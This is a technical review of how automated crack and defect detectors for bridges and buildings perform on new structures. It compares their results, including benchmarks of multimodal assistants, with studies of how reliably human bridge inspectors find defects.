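Moderate compression probably matters least. JPEG files save space by dividing the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discarding the finest detail first. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a classifier of diseased leaves started at 99.6% accuracy, stayed above 95% through four levels of JPEG compression, and fell to 68% at the fifth. Noise and lighting changes reduced its accuracy more. *AgroVisNet* attributes this to the training photographs, which were already JPEG files but were taken under controlled lighting, so the classifier was used to compression but not to noise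 or lighting changes.

Hairline cracks are much narrower than leaf spots, so crack detection may get worse sooner as image quality drops. It is worth an owner asking for the original files, because photographs sent through a messaging app may have been compressed and shrunk.

### Lines that look like cracks

A detector that learned cracks as thin dark lines will find many lines on a real structure that aren't cracks. Concrete has joints and formwork lines, which are the ridges and seams left by the boards it was poured into. *dacl10k* shows leftover formwork coated in cement slurry, which looks much like the concrete around it. In Facade390, stains, peeling, water traces, shadows, paint, vegetation and construction joints interfere with crack detection.

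Reinman and Choi's detector marked graffiti as a crack with high certainty. It made the same mistake with pipes in real photographs and with the boundary between wall and foliage in phone videos of walls. The test was hard because their training images contained cracks but no deliberate examples of graffiti, posters or pipes. Owners face the same conditions whenever their building has a feature that the training images lack.

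Detectors can also mistake markings and objects that people leave on a surface for cracks. *Multi-temporal crack segmentation in concrete structures using deep learning approaches* (2024) tested two networks on a concrete slab with sensors, cables and pencilled numbers on it. The U-Net marked a whole pencilled number and most of the darker cables as cracks, and both networks often marked the edges of the sensors and cables. Regularly inspected bridges can carry similar notes, since inspectors may write a crack's width and the date beside it.

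Hollow areas in concrete are invisible, so the dacl10k photographs show them as the outlines and hatching that someone drew on the surface after tapping it. A detector can learn to find these markings, but it will miss hollow areas on a bridge that nobody has tapped yet.

Features that look like defects cause repeated false detections. If a wall has a joint every three metres and the detector mistakes one for a crack, it will probably mistake the others too. The repetition lets reviewers dismiss these errors quickly, but a trial on a wall without joints would not reveal the problem.

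### Defects that hide each other

Defects often occur together because one causes another. Efflorescence, for example, tends to cover the crack that produced it. Flotzinger and colleagues found that in the dacl1k dataset, it hid many cracks even from the labellers.

This harms a detector in two ways. The crack is hard to see in the photograph, and the missing labels train the detector to treat a white streak with a faint line inside it as free of cracks. Their best model found cracks and efflorescence less often than any other type of damage, with recall of 36% and 50% respectively. Hidden cracks cannot be the whole explanation, because recall was also low for efflorescence.

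Other combinations of defects cause similar trouble. A spall often exposes a rusty reinforcing bar, so the labels for spalling, exposed bars and rust share the same patch of concrete. *dacl10k* contains cracks that run through heavy weathering, through graffiti or behind plants. Some of its categories are also hard to tell apart, such as spalls and rock pockets, which are gaps between the stones that the cement paste never filled. Rust stains, like damp patches, have no clear border.

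If a detector misses one of several overlapping defects, it may not matter much to the owner, because an inspector who goes to look at a marked salt deposit will probably find the crack behind it. The miss is serious when the software's results go straight into a database without a site visit, and it records a stain where there is a crack.

### Recognising the photograph instead of the damage

A network learns whatever features separate the training images by label, and these may not be the damage. A clustering test on dacl1k suggests that this happened there, since the images grouped more by collection than by type of damage.

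Flotzinger and colleagues merged collections with six labels, such as CODEBRIM, with others that only record cracks, such as BCD and SDNET2018. Images from the crack-only collections never carry the label "rust" or "exposed bar", so a network that recognises their even light and square-on view can rule out most kinds of damage without looking for any. This shortcut fails on inspection photographs, where a plain grey surface may well have rust on it. Recall for rust on dacl1k fell from 38% to 7% as the team added the public collections one after another, though the changing mix of labels alone could have caused the drop.

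Details of the plot support this reading. Flotzinger and colleagues drew it for a network trained only on general photographs and again for their best defect model. Training on defects made the groups denser, so the model had adapted to concrete, but only BCD split clearly into cracked and uncracked images. SDNET2018 formed its own group, with cracked and uncracked images mixed together, and CODEBRIM and MCDS shared a third group.

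This evidence is limited because the method reduces the 960 numbers for each image to two for plotting, which can hide a difference between cracked and sound images. The model may also use both the source of the photograph and the damage. A separate group for each collection is therefore only a warning sign, and the fall in scores on inspection photographs confirms that something went wrong.

Developers often offer reassurance in the form of heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the result. A map that follows the crack looks convincing. Li and colleagues publish such maps for their classifier but caution that, without pixel labels, they could not check them quantitatively. A few good maps selected for publication are also weak evidence of how a detector handles other images.

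### Confident about the unfamiliar

Reinman and Choi's detector misclassified graffiti with high confidence. This is a common failure, and it results from how the software computes its confidence score.

A crack classifier typically combines the evidence in an image into a number z and converts it to a score with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). A z of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a z of 4 gives 0.98. The score does not measure whether the image resembles anything in the training set, so a painted line that is darker, longer and sharper than any hairline crack can score higher than a real crack.

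A classifier trained on a fixed set of labels also has no way to answer "something else". Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain that it gives an unfamiliar image one of the labels it knows, which makes it much less reliable. It can label sound brick "crack", and it may label a kind of decay that was missing from the training set "no damage". The second error is worse because people may never look at the photograph.

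Developers can calibrate a detector by checking how often it is right at each score on a set of labelled images, then adjusting the scores to match. The correction holds only for similar sets of images. Suppose detections scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time on a set in which half the tiles are cracked. On a wall where 1 tile in 100 is cracked, even if the tiles otherwise look alike, the odds of a crack at that score fall from 4:1 to about 1:25, or about a 4% chance.

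Poor images can also make calibrated confidence scores unreliable. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested this in software that locates objects around a car. Simulated faults in the input made scores calibrated after training about as unreliable as uncalibrated ones. A version that also measured how much training data resembled each input did better.

### Warnings that the detector is out of its depth

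Two popular techniques estimate uncertainty by comparing several predictions for the same image. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, with random parts of it switched off each time. An ensemble runs several networks that were trained separately. In both cases, the software reports low confidence if the predictions differ.

*B-BACN* (2023) applies the idea to cracks and tests it on both familiar and unfamiliar crack images. Much of the useful evidence comes from other fields and is mixed.

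*Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) found that uncertainty rose as accuracy fell on unfamiliar scans, which is what a building owner would want from a detector. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) tested tables of numbers with heavy noise added, and found that the uncertainty estimates from dropout barely responded and those from the ensemble responded only partly.

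Blood vessels may be the closest comparison for thin cracks. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that dropout flagged broad areas as somewhat doubtful instead of pinpointing the errors. An ensemble of five networks gave more trustworthy scores but took about four times as long to run as a single network with dropout. Comparing the outputs for flipped or otherwise altered copies of an image showed strong disagreement along edges and thin structures, where errors are common.

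All these methods rely on disagreement to reveal errors. Five networks trained on the same photographs, none of which showed a cable, may all mistake a cable for a crack, so their agreement doesn't show that the detection is correct.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a mathematical guarantee that the sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate, say 95% of the time. For a tile, the set might be "crack", "no crack" or both. The guarantee requires the calibration images and the site images to come from the same mix. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed that the guarantee fails if either the images or the proportions of the labels change. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new source restored it.

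Even a guarantee that holds can be useless for rare defects, because it covers all tiles together. Where 1 tile in 100 is cracked, software that always answers "no crack" is right 99% of the time and exceeds the 95% target while missing every crack. A fresh set of 1,000 random tiles from that wall would contain about ten cracked tiles, too few to set a precise separate guarantee for them.

Another approach is to flag unfamiliar images before trusting any score, for example by measuring how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. If a detector separates image collections as sharply as the dacl1k model did, this might flag nearly every photograph from a new site. Those flags would be correct and a good reason to run a trial, but they wouldn't help to decide which photographs' scores to trust.

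A detector's warning about a photograph is more useful if it gives the reason. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026), a study of monument photographs, separates unrelated pictures, subjects outside the known categories and badly taken photographs, because each needs a different response. On a façade survey, the software can discard a picture of the sky, while a person has to examine a cladding material that was not in the detector's training data. A blurred photograph needs retaking, and simple checks of sharpness, exposure and ground sampling distance can find bad photographs while the drone is still on site.

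## What local data and newer models recover

When a detector fails on a new structure, researchers can label photographs of that structure and retrain the detector on them. Labelling is slow, so they have also tried artificial cracks, unlabelled photographs and large general models that may need fewer local examples. Most of these methods recover part of the lost performance, but extra data from elsewhere can make a detector worse.

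### Retraining on images from the site

In their review, Zhang and colleagues test how scores rise with the number of labelled images. Their dataset, 3DCrack, contains laser height maps of roads in Georgia at 4 mm per pixel. Like many site images, these maps show faint cracks in a wide view. They trained several networks on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the 1,139 training images. The table gives the IoU in per cent for three of the networks.

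| Labelled images | ResUNet | CrackSAM | UniMatch v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 | 45.6 | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| 570 | 64.8 | 58.8 | 47.0 |
| 854 | 69.4 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| 1,139 | 70.3 | 60.0 | 66.5 |

ResUNet is a U-Net with a deeper encoder, the half of the network that extracts features. CrackSAM is a version of Segment Anything adapted to cracks. UniMatch v2 trains on the unlabelled images as well as the labelled ones.

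ResUNet gained 19 points when the labelled images increased from 285 to 570, but less than one point from the last 285. CrackSAM was well ahead with 285 images but hardly improved after that. A large pretrained model therefore suits an owner who can label only a few images, while an ordinary network may overtake it once there are several hundred. UniMatch v2 scored worse with twice as many labels, which suggests that chance can change these scores by many points.

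Models need fewer labelled images to detect easier cracks. On the DeepCrack collection, which mostly shows clearer cracks from closer up, ResUNet reached 69.4% with a quarter of the training images and 72.5% with all of them. CrackSAM scored highest at every training-set size.

A dataset can contain far fewer photographs if each one is large. *Study on segmentation of fine cracks with water seepage on hybrid towers* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) used only 24 photographs of the concrete parts of wind-turbine towers, 18 for training and six for validation. Each was 4,284 by 5,712 pixels. The cracks were 2 to 5 pixels wide and paler than the damp concrete around them, because dust had filled them.

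A U-Net trained on whole photographs found almost nothing, with an IoU for cracks of at most 2.6%. Cutting the photographs into 2,250 tiles raised this to 56.7%, and adding rotated and flipped copies raised it to 77.5%, with 90% precision and 85% recall. These figures are probably optimistic, since the team used the same six photographs to decide when to stop training and to calculate the score. The team also doesn't state whether those six show different towers from the other 18.

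The training objective also affects the results. When the team penalised errors on crack pixels more heavily, the network marked 99.9% of the labelled crack pixels, but only 56% of the pixels it marked were cracks. An owner who would rather dismiss false calls than miss cracks might prefer that version.

### When outside data hurts

Negative transfer means that training on other data lowers the score on the images that matter. The wind-tower team found it in all three of their attempts to help the network with outside data. They trained the network on 450 images of cracks before retraining it on the tower tiles, using a different set of 450 each time:

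- public photographs of dark cracks in dry concrete
- pale cracks that a program drew on ordinary concrete textures
- pale cracks that a program drew on real damp patches from the tower photographs

Each version pretrained on crack images scored lower than a network trained on the tower tiles alone. The version pretrained on the third set, which the team had designed to look most like the target, scored lowest. All the networks had started from ImageNet, a large general image collection, so the experiment is evidence only against adding crack pretraining in this case. Zhang, Xing and colleagues suspect that 24 photographs were too few to adapt a network that had already specialised, but they can't separate this effect from that of the mismatch between the pretraining and tower images.

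The review includes a larger test of the same question. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on Khanh11k, a merged collection of roughly 11,000 crack images, after removing those from DeepCrack. They then added the training images from DeepCrack and 3DCrack and trained again. The last column comes from the earlier experiment, in which each network was trained only on the collection used to test it. All figures are IoU in per cent.

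| Tested on | Network | Outside images only | Outside and local images | Local images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCrack | ResUNet | 44.1 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| DeepCrack | DeepCrack (Liu) | 38.7 | 55.7 | 70.6 |
| DeepCrack | CrackSAM | 50.2 | 71.1 | 75.1 |
| 3DCrack | ResUNet | 27.9 | 67.0 | 70.3 |
| 3DCrack | DeepCrack (Liu) | 18.1 | 58.4 | 66.2 |
| 3DCrack | CrackSAM | 30.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

Local images added between 17 and 40 points. Leaving out the outside images added another 3 to 15 points in five of the six cases and made no difference in the sixth. The team attributes this gain to differences in viewpoint, crack style and background between the collections. The outside images also outnumbered those from 3DCrack by about ten to one, which may have contributed.

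The dacl1k results support this, since public collections added almost nothing once the detector had trained on inspection photographs. An owner who pays for local labelling should therefore ask the supplier to train the detector on the local images both with and without outside crack data, and compare the results.

### Artificial cracks

Asadi and colleagues avoid most of the work of tracing cracks by hand. Their system, CrackSegFlow, starts from a mask, which is a map of the pixels that should be crack, and generates an image to match it, so the image already has a label.

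The generator learns by flow matching. Training blends a real crack photograph x₁ with an image of random noise x₀ as x = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, where t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all photograph). The network receives the blend, t and the mask, and predicts the direction from noise to photograph, x₁ − x₀. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction. To make a new image, the software starts from fresh noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction until t reaches 1.

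A mask only one or two pixels wide is easily lost inside such a network because each layer rescales its values. CrackSegFlow therefore feeds the mask in again at every stage of the decoder, the half of the network that builds the image. The mask determines how much to scale and shift the values at each position, and an extra factor strengthens them along the crack's edges.

Another network generates the masks. It is trained on real masks grouped by how much of the image the cracks cover, so a user can choose sparse or dense cracking.

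To prepare a detector for a new collection, the team measured how much of each image the cracks covered in 10% of that collection's training masks, which is about 40 masks for most of the five collections. They then generated masks with a similar spread of coverage, with the option of varying the line widths slightly. The generator painted these cracks onto surfaces like those in the old collection. The team made four synthetic images for every training image in the new collection and trained a detector on the synthetic images alone.

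IoU rose in all 20 pairings of old and new collection, by 2.5 to 24.5 points, and the average rose from 28.2% to 41.3%. Detectors trained on real images from the test collection averaged 47.5%, so the method closed about two thirds of the gap. Averages still ranged from 34.4% to 44.5% depending on the starting collection. On S2DS, the only concrete collection, the average for detectors that started from asphalt rose from 28.9% to 44.0%.

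Part of the gain may come only from matching how thickly annotators drew the cracks, as in the transfer from CFD to CrackTree260. The method also needs somebody to trace cracks in about 40 images, which could instead be used to retrain a detector directly. Asadi and colleagues don't compare the two approaches.

CrackSegFlow can also start from a photograph of an undamaged surface instead of from random noise. The team took about 1,000 drone photographs of crack-free pavement in Illinois, with shadows, joints and painted markings, and added cracks only where a mask marked them. The detector's training images then include joints labelled as undamaged, which should reduce false calls. This would suit an owner, because photographs of undamaged wall need no tracing. But the test patches were centred on cracks, so they can't show how many false calls it would prevent.

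Simpler artificial images may not work, as the wind-tower results show. *Synergistic Perception and Generative Recomposition* describes a system that erases defects from façade photographs and blends stored defects onto the cleaned walls. Some of the resulting images were implausible, such as dirt floating in front of a wall. The researchers ran detectors on 281 of these images and got an mAP of 61.5%, but they did not test whether training on such images improves detection on real ones.

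### Learning from unlabelled photographs

A single drone survey produces thousands of unlabelled photographs. Pseudo-labelling means running the existing detector on them, treating its most confident marks as labels, and retraining it. The danger is that retraining will reinforce confident errors, such as marking joints as cracks.

Domain alignment instead trains the network to represent old and new images in the same way, so that what it learned on the old ones also works on the new ones. DACrack, a system in the review by Zhang and colleagues, aligns the appearance of the images, the network's internal features and the crack maps it produces. Other methods alter the images themselves, for example by adding or removing shadows on roads.

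In the review's own experiments, general pretraining probably helped more than unlabelled crack images did. With 285 labelled images, UniMatch v2, which also uses unlabelled crack images, scored 11 points higher than ResUNet on 3DCrack, but CrackSAM did equally well without the unlabelled images. UniMatch v2 is built on DINOv2, a general model that learned from unlabelled photographs of all kinds. The older UniMatch has a weaker encoder and scored only 26.7% with the same labels.

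CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate one kind of image into another, was trained on Khanh11k with the labels shuffled, so that no photograph was matched with its own crack map. It still reached an IoU of 62.1% on DeepCrack, compared with 50.2% for CrackSAM, which had matched labels. Its performance collapsed on the fainter cracks of 3DCrack, so good results on clear cracks don't guarantee that a method will detect hairline ones.

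Some methods use no crack labels. Singh (2026), in *Excite, Attend and Segment (EASe)*, reports a centreline IoU of 11.3% on OmniCrack30k, where earlier label-free methods scored below 1%. EASe's results varied by surface, from 35.9% on ceramic to single digits on the close-up pavement photographs of CRACK500. The best model in Benz and Rodehorst's comparison, which was trained on labels, reached 64% on the same kind of score. EASe's overall score is still far too low for an inspection.

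Labels that take less work may be a better option than no labels. In one method in the review, people mark only whether each small patch contains a crack, which cuts the labelling work by about 80%. Software then estimates which pixels show cracks.

### Large pretrained models

Rostami and colleagues adapted Segment Anything to cracks by retraining only its normalisation parameters, on the theory that moving from one image collection to another mainly changes the average and spread of the network's features. Each normalisation layer rescales its values to a standard average and spread, then multiplies them by one learned parameter, γ, and adds another, β.

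The four Segment Anything 2 models that Rostami and colleagues adapted in 2026 use the same method. The table compares their F1-scores, in per cent, with those of the first Segment Anything and of a U-Net tuned in the same way.

| Model | OmniCrack30k | Road420 | Facade390 | Concrete3k | Average of unseen sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 54.8 | 52.7 | 68.4 | 69.0 | 63.4 |
| Segment Anything | 61.2 | 64.2 | 61.7 | 75.6 | 67.2 |
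| Segment Anything 2, tiny | 62.5 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 74.5 | 69.9 |
| Segment Anything 2, small | 59.5 | 70.5 | 64.8 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Segment Anything 2, base plus | 62.0 | 62.4 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 69.5 |
| Segment Anything 2, large | 68.0 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 71.0 |

The pretrained models beat the U-Net by 4 to 8 points on average, without training on any images from the new collections. Most of that gain came from roads. On façades, only one of the five models clearly beat the U-Net. Model size made little difference to accuracy. The large version has nearly six times as many parameters as the tiny one and runs at a third of its speed, but it scored only a point higher on unseen images.

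The tuning method probably explains little of the gain, which more likely comes from the broad pretraining. The team also compared the method with full retraining on six older networks. It raised the average on unseen collections for three of them and lowered it for the other three.

Larger images might recover more. Before tuning, Segment Anything 2 scored higher on Road420 with larger images, but the team used 256 by 256 pixels to save memory.

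The newer Segment Anything 3 accepts written descriptions. *Synergistic Perception and Generative Recomposition* reports that the model needed everyday words, so the prompts described degraded plaster as "peeling" and a spall as a hole, peeling or stain. With text alone, it reached an average IoU of 57.6% on façade defects other than cracks. As with the crack masks, the model had helped to draft the reference, so this figure is probably too high.

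### General multimodal assistants

Multimodal assistants are chatbots that accept images, so an owner could upload a photograph and ask what is wrong with the wall. *Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?* tested such assistants in March 2026, without training them on the task, using 487 images from its merged benchmark, DefectBench. The assistants had to draw a box around each defect and name the types of defect in each image, choosing from cracks, material loss, stains and things attached to the wall such as plants or graffiti. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

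| Assistant | Naming, F1 | Boxes, precision | Boxes, recall | Boxes, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 74.1 | 36.1 | 53.3 | 42.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 75.0 | 35.9 | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 74.8 | 20.9 | 28.7 | 23.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9 | 16.1 | 22.4 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 84.4 | 14.6 | 4.2 | 6.5 |

The assistants were much better at naming defects than at locating them. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking was best at naming defects but nearly useless at drawing boxes around them. Even Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, the best at drawing boxes, missed almost half the defects, and nearly two thirds of its boxes were wrong. Counting was also unreliable. GPT-5.2-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview were each off by more than 0.8 defects per type on average.

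These results may overstate the assistants' performance. The benchmark excludes blurred or cluttered photographs, and some of its public images may have been in the assistants' training data. All the test images come from the four defect categories, so the test doesn't measure how often an assistant would report damage on a sound wall.

An image-editing version, Gemini-3-pro-edit, outlined defects with a mean IoU of 74.2%, but the researchers scored only the area that earlier steps had marked as containing the defect. The figure therefore measures how well the model traces a known defect and doesn't show whether it can find one.

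DefectBench did not test the assistants on grading how serious a defect was, so its results don't support using them that way. Its scores also can't be assumed to apply to the newer models the companies have released since March 2026. A supplier whose product relies on a newer assistant should be able to show its box scores on inspection photographs.

An AI assistant can also choose among the boxes drawn by ordinary detectors, as Gemini-3-Flash does in *Synergistic Perception and Generative Recomposition*. It had a small lead on mAP, but its F1-score was 64.2%, below the 67.2% of the best single detector, YOLOv12-M, and slightly above the 63.1% of a simple rule that kept only the boxes on which the detectors agreed.

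### New benchmarks and new structures

None of these experiments held out named bridges or buildings and scored each one separately. The tests of the adapted Segment Anything models come closest, because they used Road420, Facade390 and Concrete3k, which were not in the training data and presumably show different structures. But each dataset gets a single score, so an owner can't see how much performance varies between buildings.

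CrackSegFlow was also tested on other datasets, but it used labels from the test dataset. That matches the situation of an owner who is prepared to trace some local cracks, not one who wants to use the software straight away.

Researchers tested locally retrained detectors on other images from the same collection or the same set of towers. That is nearly the right test for someone who only needs to survey one bridge, provided the test photographs show parts of the bridge that were not in the training images. It gives little evidence of whether the retrained detector would work on another bridge.

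The evidence is thinnest for façades. Yang and colleagues held out whole projects but tried none of these remedies, so it is unclear how much local labels or a larger pretrained model would raise their detector's 5% average score on defects.

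## How inspectors perform, alone and with a detector

How good a detector needs to be depends partly on how many defects inspectors miss without one. In two US studies, working inspectors examined bridges and test specimens whose condition the researchers already knew. The inspectors missed many cracks and often disagreed with one another. The close-up crack tests in both studies were on steel, so they are only a rough guide to how well inspectors find cracks in concrete.

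### Ratings of the same bridge

The Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) describes the first comprehensive study of US bridge inspection. In the study, 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies had ten tasks to do on seven bridges. They worked alone on six routine inspections and two close-up inspections of steel beams. In pairs, they did another routine inspection and surveyed a bridge deck for delaminated concrete. Everyone had the same tools and time limits, which ranged from 30 minutes to three hours.

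A routine bridge inspection rates the deck, the beams and the supports from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). *Reliability of Visual Bridge Inspection* (Phares, Rolander and colleagues, 2001) compares inspectors' ratings with reference ratings from a thorough assessment by the study's own staff. One deck with a reference rating of 4, or "poor", received ratings from 2 to 7. A bridge rated 2 may have to close unless it is closely monitored, while a 7 means good condition with minor problems. That deck was among the worst cases, and in general about two thirds of the ratings were within one point of the average and 95% within two.

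At least 48% of the ratings must have been wrong, because inspectors who give the same deck different ratings can't all be right. If the reference ratings are correct, 58% were wrong. Inspectors also avoided the ends of the scale, so they tended to rate elements in poor condition too high, which is more dangerous than rating them too low.

Most detectors mark defects and don't rate bridges, so the close-up inspections, in which people had to find particular defects, are a better comparison.

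### Close inspections and local cracks

On a riveted steel bridge, 42 inspectors examined about a fifth of the structure under the deck from ladders and a lift. *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* lists how many reported each known defect.

| Defect | Inspectors who reported it |
|---|---|
| Failed paint | 100% |
| General corrosion | 98% |
| Efflorescence | 69% |
| Misaligned bearing | 50% |
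| Damage from a vehicle impact | 17% |
| Crack planted at a small weld | 7% |
| Missing rivet head, also planted | 5% |

Inspectors nearly always reported damage that was spread over the whole structure, but they usually missed defects in a single place.

A second bridge, with welded beams, had seven small crack indications at its welds. The inspectors had just over 300 chances to find one and succeeded 12 times, a recall of 3.9%. They reported cracks at only 0.6% of the sound welds. Seven of the 44 inspectors made all 12 finds.

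Many inspectors had not looked closely. Observers scored each inspector from 0 to 10 on how thoroughly they examined the welds. About 20 scored 8 or more, including six of the seven who found a crack. Nobody who scored 4 or less found any. But about 14 of the thorough inspectors found nothing, so looking closely was not enough to find cracks this small.

### Crack length and false calls in the Purdue study

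In a test at Purdue University, reported in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) had 30 inspectors look for fatigue cracks, which grow under repeated traffic loads. The inspectors worked from a lift, searching steel specimens hung about 7.6 m above the ground on a frame built like a small bridge. The main part of the test had 147 painted specimens with 70 cracks, from 13 to 137 mm long, and took just over four hours on average.

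The average inspector found 46 of the 70 cracks, or 65%. The best found 86% and the worst 31%. A crack 25 mm long had a 50% chance of being found. A crack had to be 140 mm long to have a 90% chance, which is slightly longer than any crack in the test. The results varied so much between inspectors that the team could not put a 95% confidence limit on the 140 mm figure.

Length only partly determined how hard a crack was to find. Of the 30 inspectors, 23 found the shortest crack, at a rivet hole, while nobody found an 83 mm crack at the edge of a weld. Three inspectors were no better at finding long cracks than short ones.

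The inspectors also made an average of 90 false calls each, ranging from 14 to 268. In detector terms, the average inspector had a recall of 65% and a precision of about one third. Some of the false calls were notes of "possible" cracks, but someone would still have to check each one. Inspectors who made more false calls did not find more cracks, whereas lowering a detector's threshold increases both false calls and cracks found.

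The 65% probably overstates what inspectors find in everyday work, because these inspectors knew they were being tested on cracks. The first 11 inspectors also did a routine inspection from the ground, some with binoculars. They found 4% of the cracks, partly because the bottom flanges of the beams hid some from below. A detector that analyses drone photographs is therefore much more likely to improve on an inspection from the ground than on four hours of searching from a lift.

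Drone images did not make people more consistent. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, Campbell used the same specimens for four inspections with a drone on site and 19 at a desk, and the results again varied widely.

### Concrete and façades

There seems to be no equivalent study of cracks in concrete, although *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* recommended in 2001 that researchers examine which defects inspectors find in concrete beams. The study's routine inspections offer some indirect evidence, because the researchers checked whether inspectors had made notes about serious damage:

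- 61% noted a crack that ran the full height of an abutment, the support at the end of a bridge
- 67% noted a crack along three quarters of the length of another abutment
- 76% and 88% noted deteriorated concrete beams on two bridges
- 67% and 88% noted cracking or efflorescence under the decks of two bridges

The researchers thought this damage was severe enough that nearly every inspector should have recorded it. Routine inspections don't always require notes, so some inspectors may have seen a crack without writing it down. The figures don't include crack width, so they can't show how many hairline cracks an inspector would miss.

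The study's delamination survey gives firmer data. Twenty-two teams of two searched two spans of a concrete deck, mostly by dragging a chain over it and listening for hollow sounds. The study's staff had found 19% of the area delaminated, and the cores they drilled at four disputed spots all matched their map. Only five teams came within five percentage points of the staff's figure, and three estimated less than 5%.

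The teams disagreed even more about where the delaminations were. Together, the 20 teams that drew maps marked 69% of the deck, but no spot appeared on every map. The published overlap figures imply that a spot marked by one team had only about a one in four chance of appearing on any other given team's map. Some of this disagreement probably came from teams drawing real delaminations in the wrong place, because the researchers did not let them mark the deck and gave them unlined paper.

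Tests of thermal detectors usually use tapping or chain dragging as the reference. If a single team provides that reference, the detector may be penalised for finding real delaminations that the team missed.

For façades, there seems to be no comparable count of the loose tiles, damp patches or render cracks that inspectors overlook.

### Trials of inspectors with detectors

Bartczak, Bassier and Vergauwen reported a trial on a concrete bridge near Ghent, Belgium, in *Evaluation of a UAS-based Bridge Inspection Framework with Automated Damage Candidate Suggestion* (2025). They trained a detector on 2,000 photographs of exposed reinforcement from ordinary inspections and set its threshold low. The detector drew 16,822 boxes on 1,282 drone photographs of the bridge's underside.

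The software then projected the boxes onto a 3D model of the bridge. It discarded those that landed on the road, the ground or fittings such as street lights, and those that missed the model. It merged remaining boxes whose centres lay within 30 cm of each other, which left 1,813 candidates. The reviewers went through these in about four hours, or eight seconds each, and kept 66, which took another quarter of an hour to classify. Only 24 of the 66 were exposed bars. The others included corrosion, spalls and cracks, which the detector had not been trained to find.

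The trial does not show how many defects the system missed on the bridge, because the team did not compare the 66 with the latest conventional inspection report. On 18 labelled photographs from the flight, the detector found only 42% of the damage, even with settings chosen to suit those photographs. Recall for the whole bridge may be higher, since several photographs show each spot. But dirt or a bad angle that hides a bar in one photograph may well hide it in the next. The reviewers also could not add defects that the detector had not marked.

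The time saved is also unknown, because the 4.25 hours cover only the review and the team gives no figure for a conventional inspection of the same bridge. Building the 3D model took another 28.6 hours of computing, which can run unattended.

*Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* (2026), a Japanese proposal for concrete decks, uses software only to display possible cracks. Inspectors still examine the deck up close, measure the cracks and judge the deck's condition. The model rarely missed a continuous crack in its test images, and most of its false detections were short segments. These results cover the model alone and don't measure how many cracks inspectors miss when they use it or how much time they save.

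In a project sponsored by New Mexico that ended in 2025, Gabbard and Sarlo developed a headset that lets inspectors attach notes to defects on the bridge in front of them and measures cracks from images (*Bridge Inspection Using Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence*). Professional inspectors who tried it on a bridge in Socorro found the fully automated crack measurement hard to use, and the team recommends letting the inspector guide the software or switch it off. The trials assessed usability and practicality and did not measure missed defects. The inspector has to find a defect before the headset can help document it, and the main expected saving is less copying of notes at the office.

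The Bridge Engineering Center's *Automated Assessment of Defects in Bridge Structures* (2025), written for the Iowa Department of Transportation, reports that drone photographs and a detector were significantly better than traditional inspection at finding cracks and spalls. Its summary cites a low margin of error against field data but doesn't give the number of defects that inspectors and the detector each missed on the same bridge, which is needed to support that claim.

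One experiment examined human error in AI-assisted inspection of a virtual bridge. *Automated Gaze-based Behavioral Segmentation and Temporal Representation for Bridge Inspection* (Jimenez Gil, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dalilian and colleagues found that people with more experience of flying drones inspected more accurately. That result doesn't show whether the AI reduced the number of missed cracks. The virtual cracks were also placed at random, so experienced inspectors could not benefit from knowing where cracks usually form.

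### Whether beating an inspector is enough

These studies support an argument for using detectors. Owners already rely on inspectors who miss many cracks, so a detector only has to do better than the inspectors. If inspectors find 65% of cracks and a detector finds 75%, rejecting the detector because it is imperfect leaves more cracks undiscovered.

The argument is sound if both figures refer to the same cracks, but no published study seems to compare inspectors and detectors that way. The inspectors' 65% comes from fatigue cracks in painted steel, whereas detector scores come mostly from photographs of concrete and leave out any crack the camera failed to record. Inspectors can also tap the concrete, scrape off dirt or look again from another angle.

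Even with comparable figures for inspectors and detectors, the result would depend on how the owner combines them. Suppose a bridge has 100 cracks, an inspector alone finds 65, a detector marks 60, and their misses are unrelated. If the inspector searches the whole bridge and then checks the detector's marks, the detector adds 21 of the 35 cracks the inspector missed, for a total of 86. If the inspector checks only the marks, the total is at most 60, fewer than the inspector finds alone. The 86 is optimistic because faint cracks are hard for both to find, so they tend to miss the same ones.

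A detector may miss the same kinds of defect across a whole stock of structures. If an owner uses one detector on 500 bridges and it can't detect pale cracks in damp concrete, it will probably miss them on every damp bridge, and again at the next inspection. Different inspectors may notice different things. If each had an independent 65% chance of finding a crack, only about 4% of cracks would escape three inspections, which span four years at the usual US interval of two years.

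Inspectors share some weaknesses too. All 30 inspectors in the Purdue study missed the same three cracks, which would be practically impossible if each had an independent 65% chance of finding each crack. The deck survey suggests that other errors vary from team to team. The area marked by at least five teams covered 21% of the deck and matched the true map fairly well, although the researchers chose the threshold of five because it fitted best. The objection is therefore strongest for defects that some inspectors find and the detector never does. An owner with many similar bridges should ask how many cracks a detector misses and of which types.

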